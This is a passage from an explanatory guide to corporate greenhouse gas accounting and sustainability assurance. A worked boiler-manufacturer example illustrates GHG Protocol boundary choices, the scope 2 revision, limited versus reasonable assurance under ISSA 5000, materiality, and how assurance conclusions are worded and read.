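A practitioner can trace most of these decisions to documents. The shareholder agreement shows which partner directs the foundry's finances, and operating permits and contracts show who runs it. The registry that issued the solar certificates records whether the manufacturer has cancelled them, after which nobody else can claim the same power. Earlier reports show whether the company has changed its boundary or recalculation threshold. With this evidence, the practitioner can establish whether the company applied the method it disclosed and did so consistently from year to year.

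Those files do not show whether 36,000 or 56,000 tonnes better represents the manufacturer's direct emissions. The Protocol permits both, so a practitioner could properly give a clean conclusion on any total in the table. Reasonable assurance would not change this, because the additional evidence would concern the gas meters, not which boundary the company should have chosen.

The Protocol's general principles are of limited help. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026), a list of the standard's explicit requirements, starts with five principles, including relevance and completeness. An inventory is relevant if it appropriately reflects the company's emissions and serves the people who use it. A practitioner might argue that leaving out a foundry the company runs violates this principle. The company could answer that the next item on the list allows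 it to choose its approach to the boundary. Glenk notes that the Protocol does not specify how its principles relate to one another or to its procedures, so no rule settles the disagreement.

The practitioner has some influence over disclosure. They can press the manufacturer to report the foundry's 20,000 tonnes in a note, which would let readers work out the alternative totals. They can also ask the company to justify a recent boundary change that makes its emissions look lower.

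### Where the revision stands

GHG Protocol, the organisation that writes the Protocol of the same name, is now revising these rules. Its main corporate standard dates from 2004, the scope 3 standard from 2011 and the Scope 2 Guidance from 2015. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) sets out how a single standard, published jointly with ISO, will replace all three. It schedules a draft for public comment in the second quarter of 2027 and the final text for the last quarter of 2028. In December 2025 GHG Protocol still expected to finish the corporate standard by the end of 2027. It attributes the delay mainly to having to fit ISO's procedures into the timetable.

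The working draft removes equity share as a boundary option, recommends financial control, and keeps operational control for companies that explain why they prefer it. For the manufacturer, this would eliminate the middle scope 1 figure of 44,000 tonnes but leave the overall range of 44,000 to 86,000 unchanged. The draft also recommends that, where financial control gives an incomplete picture, a company report separately from its total the emissions of other operations it runs. This would help readers more, because they would see the foundry's 20,000 tonnes.

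The draft would also make scope 3 reporting compulsory and limit what a company may leave out to 1% of its scope 1 emissions and 1% of its scope 2 emissions. The current standard requires only that companies disclose and justify their exclusions. The draft may change before publication.

Scope 2 has caused the most argument. In October 2025 the organisation proposed that large companies match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and that the power come from places that could plausibly deliver it to them. If only 45,000 of the manufacturer's 80,000 MWh of solar power coincided with its own use, 55,000 MWh of its consumption would be counted at 0.40 tonnes per MWh, and its market-based figure would rise from 8,000 to 22,000 tonnes. If the solar farms were on a grid with no plausible connection to its plants, none of the certificates would count and the figure would be 40,000 tonnes,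 more than the location-based one.

Where nobody publishes a residual mix, companies may currently use the grid average for power without certificates, which counts the claimed clean power twice. The proposal would also require them to use a fossil fuel factor instead. It would exempt most organisations from hourly matching and give existing long-term contracts some protection.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and low support for both hourly matching and the delivery rule. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, 22% of all respondents but only 12% of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents feared it would discourage companies from buying clean power and be difficult to administer and audit. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses,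 so the count is better evidence of expected costs than of which method is more accurate. Non-profit and academic respondents were evenly split.

Supporters of the stricter rule accept that it would make zero harder to reach. In an open letter of June 2026, the Clean Air Task Force (2026) called this a strength, because the progress that companies did report would be more credible. People also disagree about what makes companies' purchases useful. Some argue that demand pays for new clean capacity only when buyers must match their purchases to the time and place of their consumption and buy from newer projects. Others argue that a large, simple market raises more money for renewable power.

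The organisation's standards board may accommodate both. In an informal poll at its July meeting, a supermajority supported developing two separate market-based measures, each allowing different claims, according to the minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both measures. If they did, the manufacturer could end up publishing three scope 2 figures instead of the current two. The board passed the details to a technical working group, which was due to work on them in the second half of 2026. The board may also put parts of scope 2 out for a second public consultation.

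The Science Based Targets initiative has made hourly matching optional for now in its new net-zero standard, Trellis reports. But the initiative will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation by the hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). This disclosure would let readers judge the manufacturer's figure of 8,000 tonnes without waiting for the Protocol to settle on a method.

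The presumption of suitability rests on the process by which the Protocol makes its rules, which is also in dispute. The New Republic's *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?* describes a proposal that critics say would let timber companies take credit for carbon that forests absorb anyway. Danny Cullenward, an energy policy researcher, left the standards board in June 2026 and accused the organisation of handing forest accounting to "a secret, industry-led working group". In July the scientist Tim Searchinger resigned in protest from the World Resources Institute, one of the two bodies that convene GHG Protocol.

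These accounts come from critics and concern one part of the rules. The scope 2 consultation was public, and the organisation publishes its board minutes, so the dispute gives a practitioner little reason to doubt the method for a boiler factory's gas. For a paper or furniture company that reports carbon absorbed by forests, the practitioner would have better grounds to test whether the criteria are suitable instead of presuming so.

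The new measurement standard is not due before late 2028. Companies that first have their emissions assured under ISSA 5000, a new international assurance standard, for their 2027 reports will therefore still be measuring those emissions by rules from 2004, 2011 and 2015.

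## Choosing limited or reasonable assurance and doing the work

The boiler manufacturer chooses operational control and the market-based method, and reports 64,000 tonnes for scopes 1 and 2. It now needs a practitioner to check the figure. Unless the law sets the level of assurance, the company also chooses it before the work starts.

Suppose the company counted only 200,000 of the 220,000 MWh of gas its plants burned, because invoices for the rest never reached the people who compile the inventory. At 0.18 tonnes per MWh, the company has left out 3,600 tonnes, and the correct total is 67,600. A practitioner giving limited assurance could follow the standard and miss this error, while one giving reasonable assurance would be much more likely to find it.

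### The risk of a wrong conclusion

ISSA 5000 defines both levels by engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion on information that is materially misstated. The practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level for reasonable assurance, but accepts a higher risk for limited assurance, provided it is still acceptable in the circumstances. The risk is almost never zero at either level, because practitioners test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

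Engagement risk has three components. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises in the first place, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the practitioner misses it too. Auditors often treat the three as probabilities and multiply them:

engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose there is a 40% chance of a material error in the manufacturer's first calculation, and the company's checks miss half of such errors. The chance that the draft report contains one is then 20%. If the practitioner's procedures miss one material error in ten, the risk of a wrong conclusion is 2%. If they miss half, it is 10%. An engagement with a 2% risk might count as reasonable assurance and one with a 10% risk as limited, but the IAASB sets no percentages, and nobody can measure these probabilities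 for a real company. The formula is mainly useful for showing that the practitioner directly influences only detection risk, and so must test more when the company's own checks are weak.

In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner must still plan to obtain a "meaningful" level of assurance. ISSA 5000 explains this as a level likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

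In the standard, an L after a paragraph number marks a requirement that applies only to limited assurance, and an R marks one that applies only to reasonable assurance. Where the requirements for a task differ between the two levels, they appear side by side. Requirements without a letter apply to both.

### Understanding how the company produces the figure

For both limited and reasonable assurance, the practitioner has to understand the business, its reporting boundary and policies, and the system that turns raw data into published figures. The practitioner also has to ask managers whether they know of any fraud or suspected fraud that affects those figures.

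The two levels of assurance require different work on internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent or catch its own mistakes. For limited assurance, the practitioner can learn about these controls just by asking. For reasonable assurance, they must also evaluate whether managers have created a culture of honesty and whether the company's way of identifying reporting risks suits its circumstances. They then identify the controls that matter most to the figures, judge whether each is designed effectively, and confirm that staff use it. For limited assurance, the practitioner has to examine individual controls this way only if they plan to test and rely on them.

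At the manufacturer, the limited assurance practitioner interviews the sustainability manager, who accurately explains that the accounts department forwards each gas invoice and a colleague types the quantity into a spreadsheet. The reasonable assurance practitioner gets the same answer, then asks to see the check for missing invoices and learns that the company has none.

### Assessing where the figure could be wrong

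The practitioner next considers how likely a material misstatement is and how large it could be. For limited assurance, they do this for each disclosure as a whole, in this case the emissions from scopes 1 and 2. For reasonable assurance, they break the disclosure down into assertions, the separate things a company implies when it publishes a figure. Applied to the manufacturer's gas, the IAASB's examples of assertions look like this:

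| Assertion | What the manufacturer implies |
|---|---|
| Occurrence | It really burned the gas it counted |
| Responsibility | That gas belongs in its inventory |
| Completeness | It counted all the gas within its boundary |
| Accuracy | The quantities and the emission factor are right |
| Cutoff | It burned the gas during the reporting year |
| Presentation | It put the emissions in the right scope and described them clearly |
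| Consistency | It used last year's method, or justified and disclosed the change |

Considering each assertion separately, rather than judging the gas figure as a whole, makes it easier to see that the main risk is in completeness. The quantities come from suppliers' bills and the arithmetic is simple, but the company has no check for missing invoices. A company that wants to report low emissions is also more likely to count too little gas than too much.

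Reasonable assurance also requires the practitioner to assume that managers might override the company's controls, to treat this as one of the most serious risks, and to test the adjustments managers made while assembling the report. For limited assurance, the practitioner has to ask about material adjustments and consider whether to do more work on them. The practitioner must respond to suspected fraud at either level, but the IAASB acknowledges that the risk of missing fraud is higher with limited assurance.

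### Setting materiality

The practitioner sets a materiality threshold during planning and uses it in every later step. For a reported number, the threshold is usually a percentage of that number, and ISSA 5000 leaves the choice of percentage to professional judgement. At 5%, the threshold for the manufacturer's 64,000 tonnes is 3,200 tonnes, so the missing 3,600 tonnes are material.

The materiality threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what would affect users' decisions. With limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a greater chance of missing an error above that threshold. People sometimes mistake this for a wider margin of error.

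The materiality threshold depends on the base as well as the percentage. The gas that this year's boilers will burn over a ten-year life adds 2.16 million tonnes in scope 3. If the practitioner applied 5% to the total for all three scopes, the threshold would be about 111,000 tonnes, and the company could omit the emissions from all its plants without exceeding it. Practitioners therefore usually set materiality separately for different disclosures. Users may also tolerate different amounts of error in different figures, for example less for radioactive waste than for waste that degrades harmlessly.

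An error below the threshold can still be material. If the manufacturer had promised to keep its emissions under 65,000 tonnes, an omission of only 1,500 tonnes would hide that it had missed the target. The IAASB lists effects on targets among the signs that a misstatement is material.

Small errors can also add up to a large one. The practitioner therefore sets a second, lower figure called performance materiality, perhaps 2,400 tonnes in this case, for testing parts of the total separately. If the practitioner tests the whole total as a single population, performance materiality equals materiality.

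### Testing the figure

Practitioners can choose from the same procedures at both levels, including inspecting documents, visiting sites, recalculating, asking questions and comparing figures with related data. For limited assurance, they can rely more on questions and comparisons, test fewer items and visit fewer sites. The specific requirements also differ:

| Task | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
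|---|---|---|
| Comparing a figure with an expected value | The expectation may show only the direction of a trend | The expectation must be precise enough to identify a possible material misstatement |
| Following up a significant difference | Ask managers, then consider whether to do more | Ask managers, obtain evidence relevant to their answer and do other work as necessary |
| Responding to the most serious risks | The practitioner chooses suitable procedures | The work must include procedures designed to detect material misstatements in the figures themselves |
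| Getting confirmation from third parties | No specific requirement | The practitioner must consider it |

In the limited engagement, the practitioner starts from the plants' output. Last year the plants used 2.15 MWh of gas per boiler, and this year they made 100,000 boilers, which implies 215,000 MWh. The company reported 200,000. The 15,000 MWh gap equals 2,700 tonnes, which is below the threshold of 3,200, so the practitioner accepts the figure. The expectation was 5,000 MWh too low because the plants used slightly more gas per boiler than last year, and this hid the other 900 tonnes of the error.

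Both levels also require the practitioner to reconcile the published figure with the company's underlying records. That doesn't help find the missing invoices here, because the spreadsheet and the report both omit them and give the same total of 200,000 MWh.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner can rely on the comparison with output only if it is precise enough. If last year's ratio could be wrong by 5% in either direction, the plants' gas could have emitted 1,935 tonnes more than expected. The error behind the 2,700-tonne gap could then be up to 4,635 tonnes, so the practitioner needs other evidence.

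Testing more of the spreadsheet would not show whether invoices were missing. Suppose the plants have ten gas meters, each billed monthly, but the company's file contains only 109 of the year's 120 invoices. The practitioner could compare all 109 with the spreadsheet, find every entry correct and still not discover that 11 were missing.

To test completeness, the practitioner has to start outside the company's file. They list the meters at each plant, read them or obtain the readings, and check that each month's consumption appears in the spreadsheet. They could also ask the gas suppliers to confirm how much they delivered. Eleven invoices, covering 20,000 MWh or 3,600 tonnes, are missing. All are from one plant that changed supplier in February, and the new supplier was sending its bills to an address that nobody had added to the reporting process.

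The limited engagement would have had a better chance if the practitioner had tested gas separately, using performance materiality of 2,400 tonnes. The gap of 2,700 tonnes would have exceeded that limit, and the practitioner would have had to ask about it. Managers might have sincerely replied that a mild winter had reduced the need for heating. The practitioner could accept a plausible answer for limited assurance after considering whether more work was needed, but reasonable assurance would require evidence, such as temperature records and the share of gas used for heating.

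ISSA 5000 requires a limited assurance practitioner to follow up warning signs. A practitioner who visits a plant and notices a gas meter that is not in the spreadsheet has to keep investigating until they can conclude either that a material misstatement is unlikely or that there is one. This may take as much work as reasonable assurance. At both levels, the practitioner must also determine that a group's figures include every entity that the criteria require. A limited engagement should therefore detect the omission of the foundry, which emits 20,000 tonnes, even if it misses one plant's gas bills.

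### Dealing with errors

At both levels of assurance, the practitioner lists every misstatement they find, apart from clearly trivial ones, and asks managers to correct them. If the manufacturer agrees, its staff add the eleven invoices and look for others, and the practitioner has to check that work. The company then publishes 67,600 tonnes, and readers may never learn that the draft was wrong.

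If managers refuse to correct an error, the practitioner has to find out why and consider the reasons, which may reveal bias. The practitioner then decides whether the uncorrected errors are material, individually or together. A material error usually remains material even if another error partly offsets it. If the manufacturer had also overstated its emissions from electricity by 1,000 tonnes, the net error would be 2,600 tonnes, which is below the threshold. The practitioner would still normally treat the missing 3,600 tonnes as material, because the two errors concern different matters. A series of small errors that all make the company look better can also make the report misleading, even if none of them is material by itself. Material errors that remain uncorrected affect the practitioner's conclusion.

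### When an estimate is uncertain but not wrong

A misstatement is a difference between what the company reported and what it should have reported under its criteria. Measurement uncertainty means that even someone who applies the criteria correctly cannot get a single exact answer. The distinction matters most for scope 3 emissions, where uncertainty can be far larger than any reasonable materiality threshold.

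The 100,000 boilers that the manufacturer sold this year will emit 2.16 million tonnes if they last ten years, or 3.24 million if they last fifteen. Suppose the company has little evidence about the new model's lifespan and either assumption is defensible. It reports 2.16 million, explains the ten-year assumption and discloses the higher figure. The difference of 1.08 million tonnes is then uncertainty, and there is no misstatement to correct. If the boilers turn out to last fourteen years, that would not show that this year's estimate broke the rules.

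If the company had left 10,000 of the boilers out of the calculation, it would have understated the total by 216,000 tonnes. That is only a fifth of the uncertainty range, but it would still be a misstatement, because the company knew how many boilers it had sold and the criteria required it to count them all.

An assumption can also be a misstatement. If the company's service records show that nearly all its earlier, similar models lasted between twelve and fifteen years, the practitioner can calculate a range of 2.59 to 3.24 million tonnes. The reported 2.16 million is 432,000 tonnes below the bottom of that range. The practitioner would also be suspicious if the company assumed a ten-year product life when calculating emissions but fifteen years in its business plans, or if it had reduced the figure from fifteen to ten since last year without new evidence. The IAASB lists both inconsistency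 and unjustified changes as possible signs of bias.

The practitioner also assesses disclosure. If the company had published 2.16 million tonnes without saying that the figure depends on an assumed lifetime, readers could mistake it for a measurement. The practitioner might then find that the company had not presented the information properly.

For limited assurance on an estimate, the practitioner evaluates whether the company followed the criteria, used an appropriate method consistently and had good reasons for any changes. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must also do at least one of three things: test the method, assumptions and data behind the estimate, make an independent estimate or range, or look for evidence in events after the end of the year. The extra work makes the practitioner more likely to find the omitted boilers or the contradictory service records. It does not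 reduce the uncertainty about how long a new boiler will last, so it does not make a scope 3 estimate more precise.

### How much work "limited" involves

Reasonable assurance has a fairly narrow meaning because the practitioner always aims for a low risk of a wrong conclusion. Limited assurance covers everything below that, down to the minimum that counts as "meaningful". In the earlier calculation, the draft had a 20% chance of containing a material misstatement. If one limited engagement missed 30% of such misstatements and another missed 80%, the risk of a wrong conclusion would be 6% in the first and 16% in the second, but both reports could use the same label.

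European guidance shows how little work limited assurance can require. In 2024 the Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB), which brings together the EU's national audit regulators, issued non-binding guidelines for limited assurance under the CSRD. According to CEAOB (2024), practitioners may test controls or individual items, such as invoices, but do not have to. They should "remain critical" of estimates but need not test the details behind them. In the first year, because of time pressure, they may also simply identify the disclosures where material misstatements are likely to arise instead of doing the usual risk assessment.

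The final guidelines are less demanding than the CEAOB's consultation draft, which listed random or targeted sampling among its examples of procedures and had no exemption for the first year. The practitioner still has to gather enough evidence to support a conclusion. But at the manufacturer, the practitioner could follow the guidelines without checking any gas bills if interviews and comparisons provided that evidence.

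ISSA 5000 is more demanding because it has no first-year exemption from risk assessment and requires reconciliation with the company's records. The practitioner still decides how many sites to visit and how many invoices to examine, if any. A limited assurance practitioner may also use procedures that are required only for reasonable assurance. Counting the manufacturer's gas invoices would have taken a few minutes and revealed that eleven were missing.

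This flexibility is useful because sustainability reports cover varied subjects. A sensible amount of work on litres of water would be excessive or impossible for a description of the company's relations with its neighbours. Practitioners can also concentrate on what matters most in a particular company. The disadvantage is that buyers can compare prices more easily than effort. A company that wants only the label has a reason to choose the firm that proposes the least work, and a reader can't tell from the word "limited" whether it did. To address this, ISSA 5000 requires a limited assurance report to summarise the procedures in enough detail to show users how much assurance the practitioner obtained.

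### What speaks for each level

The most obvious advantage of limited assurance is its lower cost, although public figures are rough. Greenomy, which sells reporting software, cites an analysis by EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's sustainability reporting standards, that estimated the yearly cost of limited assurance at 20–30% of the average cost of financial assurance. Position Green, another supplier of sustainability services, gives an average of €320,000 a year for listed companies that were already reporting under the EU's older rules. Neither figure shows how much extra a company would pay for reasonable assurance. The preamble to the CSRD, which the CEAOB quotes, describes the work for reasonable assurance as "significantly greater", mainly because practitioners have to examine controls and test the figures in detail. The company also has to document its controls and make staff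 available.

Weak controls are a practical reason to start with limited assurance. Sometimes testing the figures alone cannot provide enough evidence, for example when thousands of automatic sensor readings feed straight into a total and leave no other record. The practitioner then has to test the controls too, and if they are poor, may be unable to obtain reasonable assurance. A few years of limited assurance give the company time to improve its systems.

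Weak controls also give readers reason to want more checking. If the manufacturer's checks missed 90% of errors instead of 50%, the chance of a material misstatement in the draft would rise from 20% to 36%. A limited engagement that missed half of these misstatements would leave an 18% risk of a wrong conclusion. ISSA 5000 therefore requires more persuasive evidence at both levels as the assessed risk increases. When controls are very weak, the work needed to respond properly may greatly reduce the cost advantage of limited assurance.

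Limited assurance also suits estimates that rely on data the company does not hold. The manufacturer's steel supplier may confirm that it emits 0.6 tonnes per tonne of steel, but according to the IAASB, when the reporting company has no independent records, such a confirmation only restates the supplier's own records. The practitioner would need another source, such as an assurance report on the supplier's emissions, and may not have access to the steelworks to do more. Limited assurance requires less evidence than reasonable assurance, but the practitioner still needs enough to support a conclusion.

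The strongest reason to pay for reasonable assurance is that someone will act on the reported figure. A bank might charge the manufacturer less interest if the company's emissions stay below 65,000 tonnes. The reported 64,000 tonnes would earn the discount but the correct 67,600 would not, so the bank has good reason to want the meters checked. The same applies when emissions determine a carbon tax bill or managers' bonuses. For a figure that readers use only as background, limited assurance may be enough.

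Investors are used to audited accounts and may expect the same confidence in sustainability figures, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), so they may prefer reasonable assurance. Most jurisdictions that have introduced or are introducing compulsory assurance are starting with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance later. The EU dropped its planned move to reasonable assurance in February 2026, as Ciferi reports.

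Once the work is under way, the practitioner must refuse a company's request to switch from reasonable to limited assurance unless there is a reasonable justification. If the company insists without one, the practitioner must withdraw where the law allows. Even when a switch is justified, the practitioner may not disregard evidence already obtained. If the manufacturer asked for limited assurance after the missing invoices came to light, the practitioner would still have to take the 3,600 tonnes into account.

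### Two levels in one report

A company can choose different levels of assurance for different information. In what the IAASB calls a combined engagement, the practitioner obtains reasonable assurance on some information and limited assurance on the rest, and presents both conclusions in one report. The manufacturer might buy reasonable assurance for scopes 1 and 2, where meters and invoices exist, and limited assurance for scope 3. In later years, it could move scope 3 categories to reasonable assurance as its suppliers' data improved.

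The practitioner plans the two parts separately. For gas, they assess the risks for each assertion, examine the controls and trace meter readings to the spreadsheet. For emissions from the boilers' use, they may only need to evaluate the method and ask about changes, unless something looks wrong. Some evidence serves both parts. For example, the number of boilers produced helps them judge how much gas the factories used and whether the sales figure in the scope 3 estimate is plausible.

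Combined engagements let a company spend more where checking is most effective, but readers may overestimate how much the reasonable assurance covers. The manufacturer's 64,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 are about 3% of its total across all three scopes. Nearly all of the other 97% comes from the estimate that assumes a ten-year life, which has only limited assurance. If the company publishes a single total for all three scopes, the practitioner should not let it imply that reasonable assurance covers the whole amount.

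## Writing the conclusion and reading it

Readers of the boiler manufacturer's figures see only the assurance report, a short document that the company publishes with its own report, and not the practitioner's files. They have to work out from it what the practitioner checked, how thoroughly and with what result. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contains eight model reports for practitioners to adapt.

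### The parts of an assurance report

Suppose the manufacturer buys limited assurance on its scope 1 and 2 emissions and leaves scope 3 out of the engagement. A report that followed the IAASB's models would have these main parts, with the conclusion at the top:

| Part | What the practitioner writes there | In the manufacturer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | What the work covered, the year, the criteria, the level of assurance and the result | Scope 1 and 2 emissions of 64,000 tonnes, under the GHG Protocol, with limited assurance |
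| Basis for conclusion | The assurance standard, the ethics and quality rules, and the reasons for any result that is not clean | ISSA 5000 and the international ethics code |
| Emphasis of matter and other matter | Points that readers need to understand the figures or the engagement | Nobody assured last year's figures |
| Other information | Material in the same document that the practitioner read but did not test | The scope 3 estimate and the chairman's statement |
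| Responsibilities | Who prepared the figures and who checked them | Managers calculated the tonnage and the practitioner tested it |
| Inherent limitations | Significant uncertainties in the measurement | Scientists' incomplete knowledge of some emission factors |
| Summary of work | The procedures, for limited assurance only | Interviews and a comparison of gas use with output |

The practitioner signs and dates the report and, if the company is listed, normally has to name the person who led the work.

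A useful summary of the work for the manufacturer might read: "We interviewed the sustainability manager, compared the plants' gas use with their output and agreed the published total to the company's spreadsheet." An experienced reader would notice that it doesn't mention invoices or meters. "We gained an understanding of the reporting process" would not reveal such a gap, yet Kamp-Roelands found similar phrases in Dutch reports for 2023, describing the work on how companies chose their topics. The IAASB's staff left the summaries blank in their model reports, partly to avoid encouraging boilerplate.

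When one report gives limited assurance on some figures and reasonable assurance on others, the summary of procedures can mislead readers. The practitioner lists procedures only for the figures with limited assurance, so the work on those figures can look more thorough than the work on the others. The IAASB therefore suggests that the practitioner explain why the list is there.

Eumedion, which represents shareholders in the Netherlands, has asked for sustainability assurance to include an equivalent of "key audit matters", the issues that financial auditors describe as having mattered most in their work. Eight of the 45 Dutch reports for 2023 had one, usually about scope 3. ISSA 5000 does not provide for them because, according to Kamp-Roelands, the standard-setters thought they might confuse readers alongside the summary of work.

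### Negative and positive wording

After the limited engagement, which missed the eleven gas invoices, the manufacturer published 64,000 tonnes. After the reasonable assurance engagement, it published 67,600. The two practitioners would write:

| Limited assurance conclusion | Reasonable assurance opinion |
|---|---|
| "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's scope 1 and 2 emissions of 64,000 tonnes are not prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the GHG Protocol." | "In our opinion, the company's scope 1 and 2 emissions of 67,600 tonnes are prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the GHG Protocol." |

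Both statements are honest, although the 64,000-tonne figure is materially wrong. The reasonable assurance practitioner gives an opinion on the figure itself. The limited assurance practitioner reports the result of a search, so how much comfort a reader can take depends on how hard the practitioner looked. The practitioner must also state that the level of assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

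The wording of the conclusion also depends on the type of criteria. Some criteria, including IFRS S1 and S2, require a company to present its situation fairly as well as meet each specific rule, which can mean adding information that no specific rule requires. The practitioner then has to consider the overall presentation and writes "fairly presented" instead of "prepared in accordance with". Under such criteria, a manufacturer whose chosen boundary excludes a foundry it runs could follow the boundary rule and still have to disclose the foundry.

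Auditors have become reluctant to use the word "fairly". It was common in Dutch reports for 2023. Kamp-Roelands found it in none of the conclusions for 2024, although the EU's audit regulators had suggested it. In nearly all of those conclusions, the auditors stated that the information was in accordance with the criteria. Kamp-Roelands suggests that companies and auditors may see "fair presentation" as a greater litigation risk.

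### When the conclusion is not clean

A practitioner gives an unmodified, or clean, conclusion after gathering enough evidence and finding no uncorrected material misstatement. Otherwise the practitioner must modify the conclusion. The type of modification depends on the kind of problem and on whether the practitioner judges it to be pervasive, meaning that its effects spread through the information or are fundamental to understanding it.

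| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The information is misstated and managers have not corrected it | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The practitioner cannot get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

In a qualified conclusion, the practitioner accepts the information "except for" a stated matter. If the manufacturer's managers refused to add the missing invoices, the practitioner would write that the figure omits 3,600 tonnes from gas burned at one plant, and readers could add them to the figure themselves. A qualification for lack of evidence is less helpful. If a fire had destroyed one plant's gas records and the supplier could not replace them, the practitioner could warn readers about the plant but not estimate the error.

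KPMG gave a qualified conclusion of this kind on the 2023 scope 3 emissions of DSM-Firmenich, a Dutch-Swiss group formed by a merger that year. The group had estimated part of its scope 3 emissions from spending data for the whole calendar year, but its consolidated accounts began only at the merger date. KPMG could not fully reconcile the spending data with the accounts and was unsure whether the emissions data were complete. Kamp-Roelands found one other qualified conclusion among the Dutch reports for 2023, and none for 2024, the first year of the EU's rules.

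An adverse conclusion means the assurance provider has found that the information as a whole does not meet the criteria. If the manufacturer had left out the foundry as well as the invoices, and managers had refused to correct either omission, more than a third of the true total would be missing and an adverse conclusion would be likely. In one of the IAASB's examples of an adverse conclusion, the law requires a company to complete a double materiality assessment, covering both its effects on people and the environment and the effects of sustainability matters on its finances. The company does not finish the assessment and reports under a different standard instead.

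Even with limited assurance, the practitioner states an adverse conclusion without a double negative, writing that the information "is not prepared in accordance with" the criteria. Because the practitioner must follow up any suspected material error, a limited engagement can support a firm finding that a figure is wrong, but not that it is right.

With a disclaimer, the practitioner gives no conclusion. In another of the IAASB's examples, a company estimates what share of its orders from one location was deforestation-free. The location brings in 80% of the company's revenue, but managers cannot produce records to support the estimate. The practitioner writes "we were engaged to conduct" the work instead of "we have conducted" it. The practitioner also leaves out the summary of procedures, because including it might suggest that the procedures had been enough.

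The scope of the engagement affects how serious a problem looks. In a long sustainability report, a few wrong water figures might lead to a qualified conclusion. If the engagement covers only a water-use report for the local authority, the IAASB treats several uncorrected material errors as possible grounds for an adverse conclusion.

### Warnings that leave the conclusion clean

An emphasis of matter paragraph points readers to something the company has already disclosed that is fundamental to understanding its report. EY's British firm included one in its 2023 assurance report for RELX, an information and analytics company, to highlight uncertainty about renewable electricity, because 20% of RELX's renewable energy certificates came from foreign countries. A reader who cares where the power came from has reason to read RELX's note, but EY did not find the figures materially wrong.

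The inherent limitations section covers uncertainties managers faced in measuring the subject, such as weak supplier data or assumptions about the future. The practitioner has to describe significant ones even if the company has not disclosed them. An emphasis paragraph, by contrast, cannot make up for a missing disclosure, because it must refer to something the company has published.

The manufacturer's assumption that its boilers last ten years illustrates the difference between these warnings and a modified conclusion. If the engagement also covered scope 3, and the assumption were defensible and properly disclosed, the practitioner could give a clean conclusion and describe the uncertainty as an inherent limitation. If meeting the company's main climate target also depended on the assumption, and the company explained this, the practitioner might add an emphasis paragraph.

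If the company's service records contradicted the assumption, managers would have to correct the estimate or accept a modified conclusion. The IAASB states that an emphasis paragraph is not a substitute for a modified conclusion. A reader cannot easily tell whether a practitioner followed that rule, because the evidence behind the company's assumption is in the practitioner's files.

### A checklist for readers

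A clean conclusion can be correct and still tell the reader much less than it seems to. Four checks reveal the most common gaps:

- Find out which figures the conclusion covers. Shell's assurance for 2023 covered only its CO2 information, so readers had no assurance on anything else in its sustainability reporting. A third of the Dutch assurance reports that year covered only specific indicators. Some companies spread the assured figures through the annual report and marked them with symbols, which made it hard to see what the practitioner had left out.
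- Look up the criteria. CFA Institute (2024), an association of investment professionals, points out that the criteria for Coca-Cola's 2022 report included the company's own manuals, listed in appendices to the assurance statements. It advises investors to read such appendices and judge whether the criteria are reasonable for the business. In 16 of the 45 Dutch reports for 2023, the company's own criteria were the only ones.
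- Check whether anyone assured the earlier figures. Suppose the manufacturer reports a 9% fall, from 70,000 tonnes last year to 64,000. If last year's unchecked figure should have been 66,000, the fall was only 3%. Kamp-Roelands found that some companies excluded earlier figures from assurance even after years of reporting, possibly because they had introduced new indicators or changed old ones.
- Read the paragraph on who may rely on the report. KPMG's assurance report in Unilever's 2024 annual report restricts this to Unilever itself.

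ISSA 5000 will make the check on earlier figures easier. When the conclusion does not cover last year's figures, the practitioner has to tell readers if nobody assured them, if a different firm did, or if the earlier engagement had a different scope or level of assurance.

KPMG wrote that it had prepared the Unilever report only for the company, to meet needs the two had agreed on. KPMG allowed publication so that Unilever could show it had obtained independent assurance. Anyone else relies on the report at their own risk, and KPMG accepts no liability to them as far as the law allows.

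This is an odd position for work meant to give outsiders confidence, but practitioners have a reason for it. Investors, customers, campaigners and neighbours of a factory may all read a sustainability report, and no fee could cover claims from everyone who might say they relied on it. Kamp-Roelands sees the same concern in how practitioners address their reports. None of the 108 Dutch reports for 2023 and 2024 was addressed to the wider group of people who use sustainability information. Most were addressed to shareholders and the supervisory board, and ten of the 2024 reports were addressed only to the company's managers.

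A restriction on liability removes one incentive for care, since a reader who loses money by relying on a careless report would find it harder to claim compensation. That reader has to depend more on regulators and on the firm's concern for its reputation. The restriction does not make the conclusion less accurate, and KPMG still had to follow its professional standards.

### Whether readers notice the level

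This careful wording helps only if readers understand it. Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, tested this with 117 MBA students, who stood in for private investors, and 110 experienced auditors. Everyone read about a fictional electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water. They saw a disclosure showing that it had beaten its water target, and an assurance report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. They rated, on 11-point scales, how confident they were that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

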